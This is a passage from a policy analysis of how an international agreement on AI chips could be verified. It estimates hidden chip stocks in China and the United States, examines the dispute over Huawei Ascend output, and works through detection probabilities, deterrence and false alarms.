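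The number of possible witnesses may also fall. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over more of this work. Fewer researchers would then know what a hidden data center is doing, though people would probably still build and maintain it.

### Spies and the politics of secrecy

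National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the producer state's consent by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and breaking into company networks. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national governments, since few states would join an agreement whose inspectors could also spy on them. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

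A government that discovers hidden chips through espionage may find it hard to convince anyone else. It could expose an informant by publishing the evidence, but if it doesn't publish, others can say it made up the claim. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the Security Council, and much of it proved false. Intelligence is therefore most useful for deciding where inspectors should look, if the agreement lets them go there.

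China's political system makes most of these methods harder to use there. Former US officials say China killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. In 2023 it widened its espionage law to cover more kinds of documents and data, and police raided the offices of foreign firms that research Chinese companies. Analysts who estimate Huawei's output depend on some of the same kinds of sources. A Chinese engineer who told them about an unreported production line could face a long prison sentence.

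The United States is more open, with a free press and many companies that report to shareholders. Federal law protects employees who report wrongdoing in a classified program to Congress or an inspector general, but an employee who told a Chinese inspector would have no such protection and could be prosecuted as a spy. An agreement that relied on American and Chinese whistleblowers would therefore require both countries to change their laws before employees could safely speak.

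## How accurate the checks would have to be

Foreign suppliers, inspectors and outside researchers could each find some of the chips that a producer state left out of its declaration, but they would probably not find all of them. Whether that matters depends on what the state could do with the rest. The IAEA, which faces a similar question with plutonium, treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A measurement error of 1% at a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year could therefore hide enough for ten bombs. The equivalent for AI chips is to work out how large a model the missing chips could train.

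### What the missing chips could train

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had a little under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025: about 1.2 million that it had legally imported or made, and another 660,000 (the median estimate) that smugglers had brought in. Epoch AI also says that the smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's computing capacity, so the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that the United States controlled more than 70% of the total, which would be at least 15 million.

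The amount of training that a group of chips can do is

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format long used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they average 40% of that rate. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. One million H100s would perform that many in about two weeks, and 100,000 would need about five months.

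| Share hidden | Hidden in China, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 | Hidden in the United States, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 2 years | 150,000 | 3 months |
| 5% | 100,000 | 5 months | 750,000 | 19 days |
| 20% | 400,000 | 5 weeks | 3 million | 5 days |

These times assume that the hidden chips can work together on one model. Spreading them over many small sites would slow the work down. But IFP notes that the H100 is about twice as fast in the 8-bit format that AI companies have begun to use for training, which could halve the times.

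The United States has far more AI chips than China, so the same percentage error in its declaration would conceal far more computing. If the United States left 5% of its chips out of its declaration, the missing chips would equal more than a third of China's total. China would therefore need to check the American declaration more accurately than the United States would need to check the Chinese one.

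### What each kind of rule could tolerate

An agreement might cap the size of any single training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with such caps, and the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. The table shows how many hidden H100-equivalents could reach each cap within a year, again at 40% use. It also includes the 5 × 10^26 example.

| Cap, in operations | Hidden chips needed | Share of China's stock | Share of the US stock |
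|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (Scher and colleagues) | 80 | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| 10^25 (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*) | 800 | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| 5 × 10^26 (example) | 40,000 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 10^27 (two other proposals) | 80,000 | 4% | 0.5% |

A count accurate to 2% might be good enough to enforce the highest cap on China, but not on the United States. No national count could be accurate enough to enforce the two lowest caps, because a state could break them with chips that would fit in a few rooms. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would use monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s as well as a national count, so inspectors would have to look for small sites in addition to checking totals.

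If a state's total stock is capped, the checks can miss more chips when the cap is high. Suppose the United States and China are each allowed 10 million H100-equivalents, and one of them hides another 500,000. It would have 5% more than it should, which probably wouldn't change the balance between them much.

Deep cuts make the same error more serious, as a commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's proposal to destroy chips pointed out. Suppose a state with 2 million H100-equivalents declares 1.9 million and agrees to destroy 90%. It keeps 190,000 of the declared chips and the 100,000 it hid. An honest state would have kept 200,000, so the cheater ends up with 45% more.

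If an agreement requires only transparency, an error of 20% may be acceptable. Its main purpose would be to stop each government from planning for an imaginary buildup by the other, and the totals would still show the United States far ahead of China if either were off by 20%. The figures would also show the right growth rate if the same share of chips was missing every year. They would be misleading if the missing share changed, since a state that hid most of its new chips could appear to have stopped adding them.

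### The dispute over Huawei's output

Public estimates are not accurate enough for most of these rules. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest came from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, who told Congress that Huawei could make "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips that year, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. An analyst at Mizuho Securities expected Huawei to ship 700,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). SemiAnalysis gave the highest estimate, 805,000, and said the US government's figure was far too low.

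The difference between 200,000 and 805,000 Ascend chips is about 400,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate. That is 20% of China's stock and enough to perform 5 × 10^26 operations in five weeks.

The commenter on Greenblatt's proposal was referring to a smaller disagreement, the 50% gap between SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg. Bloomberg's figures came from unnamed people familiar with Huawei's plans. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that the company planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds. SemiWiki (2025) puts the number of dies for 2025 at about 1 million. SemiAnalysis counts chips instead of dies, and says that 653,000 of the 805,000 were 910Cs, which have two dies each. If the others had one each, Huawei used about 1.46 million dies, 46% more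 than in the Bloomberg figures. This is probably the gap the commenter had in mind.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts.

| What is counted, for 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Bloomberg and SemiWiki | How much higher SemiAnalysis is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910Cs | 653,000 | About 300,000 | About 120% |
| Ascend dies | About 1.46 million | About 1 million | 46% |
| All Ascend chips | 805,000 | About 700,000 | 15% |

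The 700,000 in the last row assumes that Huawei put every die not used in a 910C into a chip with one die. Some may have stayed in storage, since SemiWiki says the published numbers include inventory. Others would have been lost in packaging. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that, according to CSIS's industry sources, only about 75% of 910Cs survive that step. At that rate, 2 million dies become 750,000 working chips instead of 1 million. If an agreement didn't define the unit, two governments reporting honestly could disagree by 15% or 120%.

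Analysts also misread one another. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, says SemiAnalysis estimated that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei to 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025. But that is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026, based on Chinese memory alone, and McGuire seems to have applied it to the wrong year. He then calls 800,000 chips in 2025 an aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published a figure slightly above 800,000 three months earlier.

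The forecasts for 2026 are just as hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis expected the memory shortage to keep Huawei below 1 million chips unless it got more foreign memory. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, half of them Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM. If so, a verifier who used HBM supplies to set an upper limit on Huawei's output would miss about 750,000 chips.

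Smuggling adds more uncertainty than the dispute over Huawei. With Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips, China's total could be from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may have better information, but the commenter on Greenblatt's proposal doubted they would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. No public evidence settles this.

### Chips made before the agreement

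Inspectors could count new chips at the factory from the day an agreement started, but they would have no trusted record of the chips a producer state had made for itself before then. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under monitoring because states declare them when they join. A state would have its best opportunity to cheat when making that declaration.

In an invented example, a state joins the agreement with 2 million H100-equivalents and hides 400,000 of them. It then adds 1 million a year, and inspectors at its factories miss 2% of the new chips. After four years, the state has 6 million, of which 480,000 are hidden. The hidden share has fallen from 20% to 8%, but five-sixths of the hidden chips date from before the agreement. Raising the factory count from 98% to 100% would therefore help much less than a better count at the start.

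New chips can quickly overtake old ones in total computing power. IFP estimates that about 5 million of Nvidia's older Hopper chips and 3.1 million of its newer Blackwells had been installed by the end of 2025, with the Hoppers providing only 35% of their combined computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, slightly more than the world had at the start of the year. The share of the world total held in a hidden stock of 400,000 H100-equivalents would therefore fall from 1.8% to less than 1% in a year. The change would be slower in China, because Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than half of what the country already had.

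Old chips also become less useful for the largest models. According to IFP, recent generations remained in use for frontier training for about four years on average, and Nvidia's faster release schedule will probably shorten that period. But a generation can stay important for most of that time. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, which Nvidia announced in 2022.

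This gradual decline helps with a rule about each state's share of the world's computing, but does much less for a fixed cap on training runs. 400,000 hidden H100s can still perform 5 × 10^26 operations in five weeks, however many newer chips exist elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities, so old chips could become more useful to a cheater over time. The opening stock would matter for longest under the strictest agreement, one that stopped the production of AI chips, because no new chips would arrive to outnumber the old ones.

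### Checks that fail together

Several weak checks can make a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose South Korean memory records have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden stock, satellite images 40%, and whistleblowers 30%. If these chances are independent, the chance that the stock escapes all three is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

The three checks together would therefore expose it 79% of the time.

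Now suppose a verifier uses a chipmaker's published revenue, its audited accounts and a national chip registry, with the same chances of success. All three start from the chipmaker's own sales records, so they are likely to fail together if the government has had those records changed. In the worst case, the two weaker checks catch nothing that the strongest misses, and the stock goes undetected 50% of the time.

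Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, and say that a full version of each could verify compliance on its own. If the layers were fully independent, and each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But two of the six are whistleblower programs and interviews, and a government could defeat both by staffing a secret site with loyal people. Repeated checks aren't fully independent either, since a satellite that missed an underground cooling plant in March will probably miss it again in September.

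Independent evidence is hard to find in practice. Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, but the methods use some of the same cases, and both depend heavily on investigative journalism. The first, based on indictments and press reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The second, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold, gave a median of about 700,000, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The medians are fairly close, but the ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

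Estimates made by different methods can also share an error. Epoch AI warns that its figures for different companies' holdings of Nvidia chips all depend on its estimate of Nvidia's total sales. If that estimate is too low, adding up the companies' holdings won't reveal the error.

### How much risk of exposure would be enough

A verifier may not need to catch every violation. Suppose a government has a chance *p* of being caught, would gain *G* if it got away with cheating, and would lose *L* if it didn't. Cheating doesn't pay if

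*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If cheating has a 79% chance of being exposed, the loss from exposure needs to be only a little more than a quarter of the gain from cheating to deter it. At 50% the loss has to exceed the gain, and at 10% it has to be more than nine times the gain. On this view, checks too weak to prove compliance could still deter cheating. A government that cheats also has to avoid detection every year, since being caught once is enough to expose it.

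This argument's weakness is that nobody knows *G* or *L*. A government that expected AI to give it a decisive military advantage might accept a large risk. The loss depends on how other states would respond, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Smugglers take considerable risks for money alone. Epoch AI's central assumption is that outsiders have detected about 25% of the computing power diverted to China, yet it estimates that smuggling increased in 2025. But a government has more to lose from exposure than the private businesses that smuggle chips.

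Suppose each of the three independent checks also raises a false alarm for 5% of honest declarations. If inspectors treat any single alarm as a violation, they catch 79% of the cheaters but wrongly accuse about 14% of the honest states. Among 100 declarations, five of them false, they would make about four correct accusations and 14 wrong ones. If inspectors instead require two checks to agree, they wrongly accuse fewer than 1% of honest states but catch only 35% of the cheaters.

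Wrong accusations could destroy an agreement, because an honest state that expected to be accused anyway would have less reason to comply. Ignoring small discrepancies is also risky. Random errors tend to cancel out over many counts, but a state that knew inspectors ignored gaps below 5% could deliberately hide 4%, which for the United States would be 600,000 H100-equivalents.

After a first alarm, inspectors could ask for shipping documents, then visit a warehouse, and report a violation only if the state couldn't explain the gap. This would let them act on weak evidence without accusing many honest states, but it would take time. If these steps took three months, a state with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be a little over halfway through a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, and a state with 750,000 would have finished it in the first three weeks.
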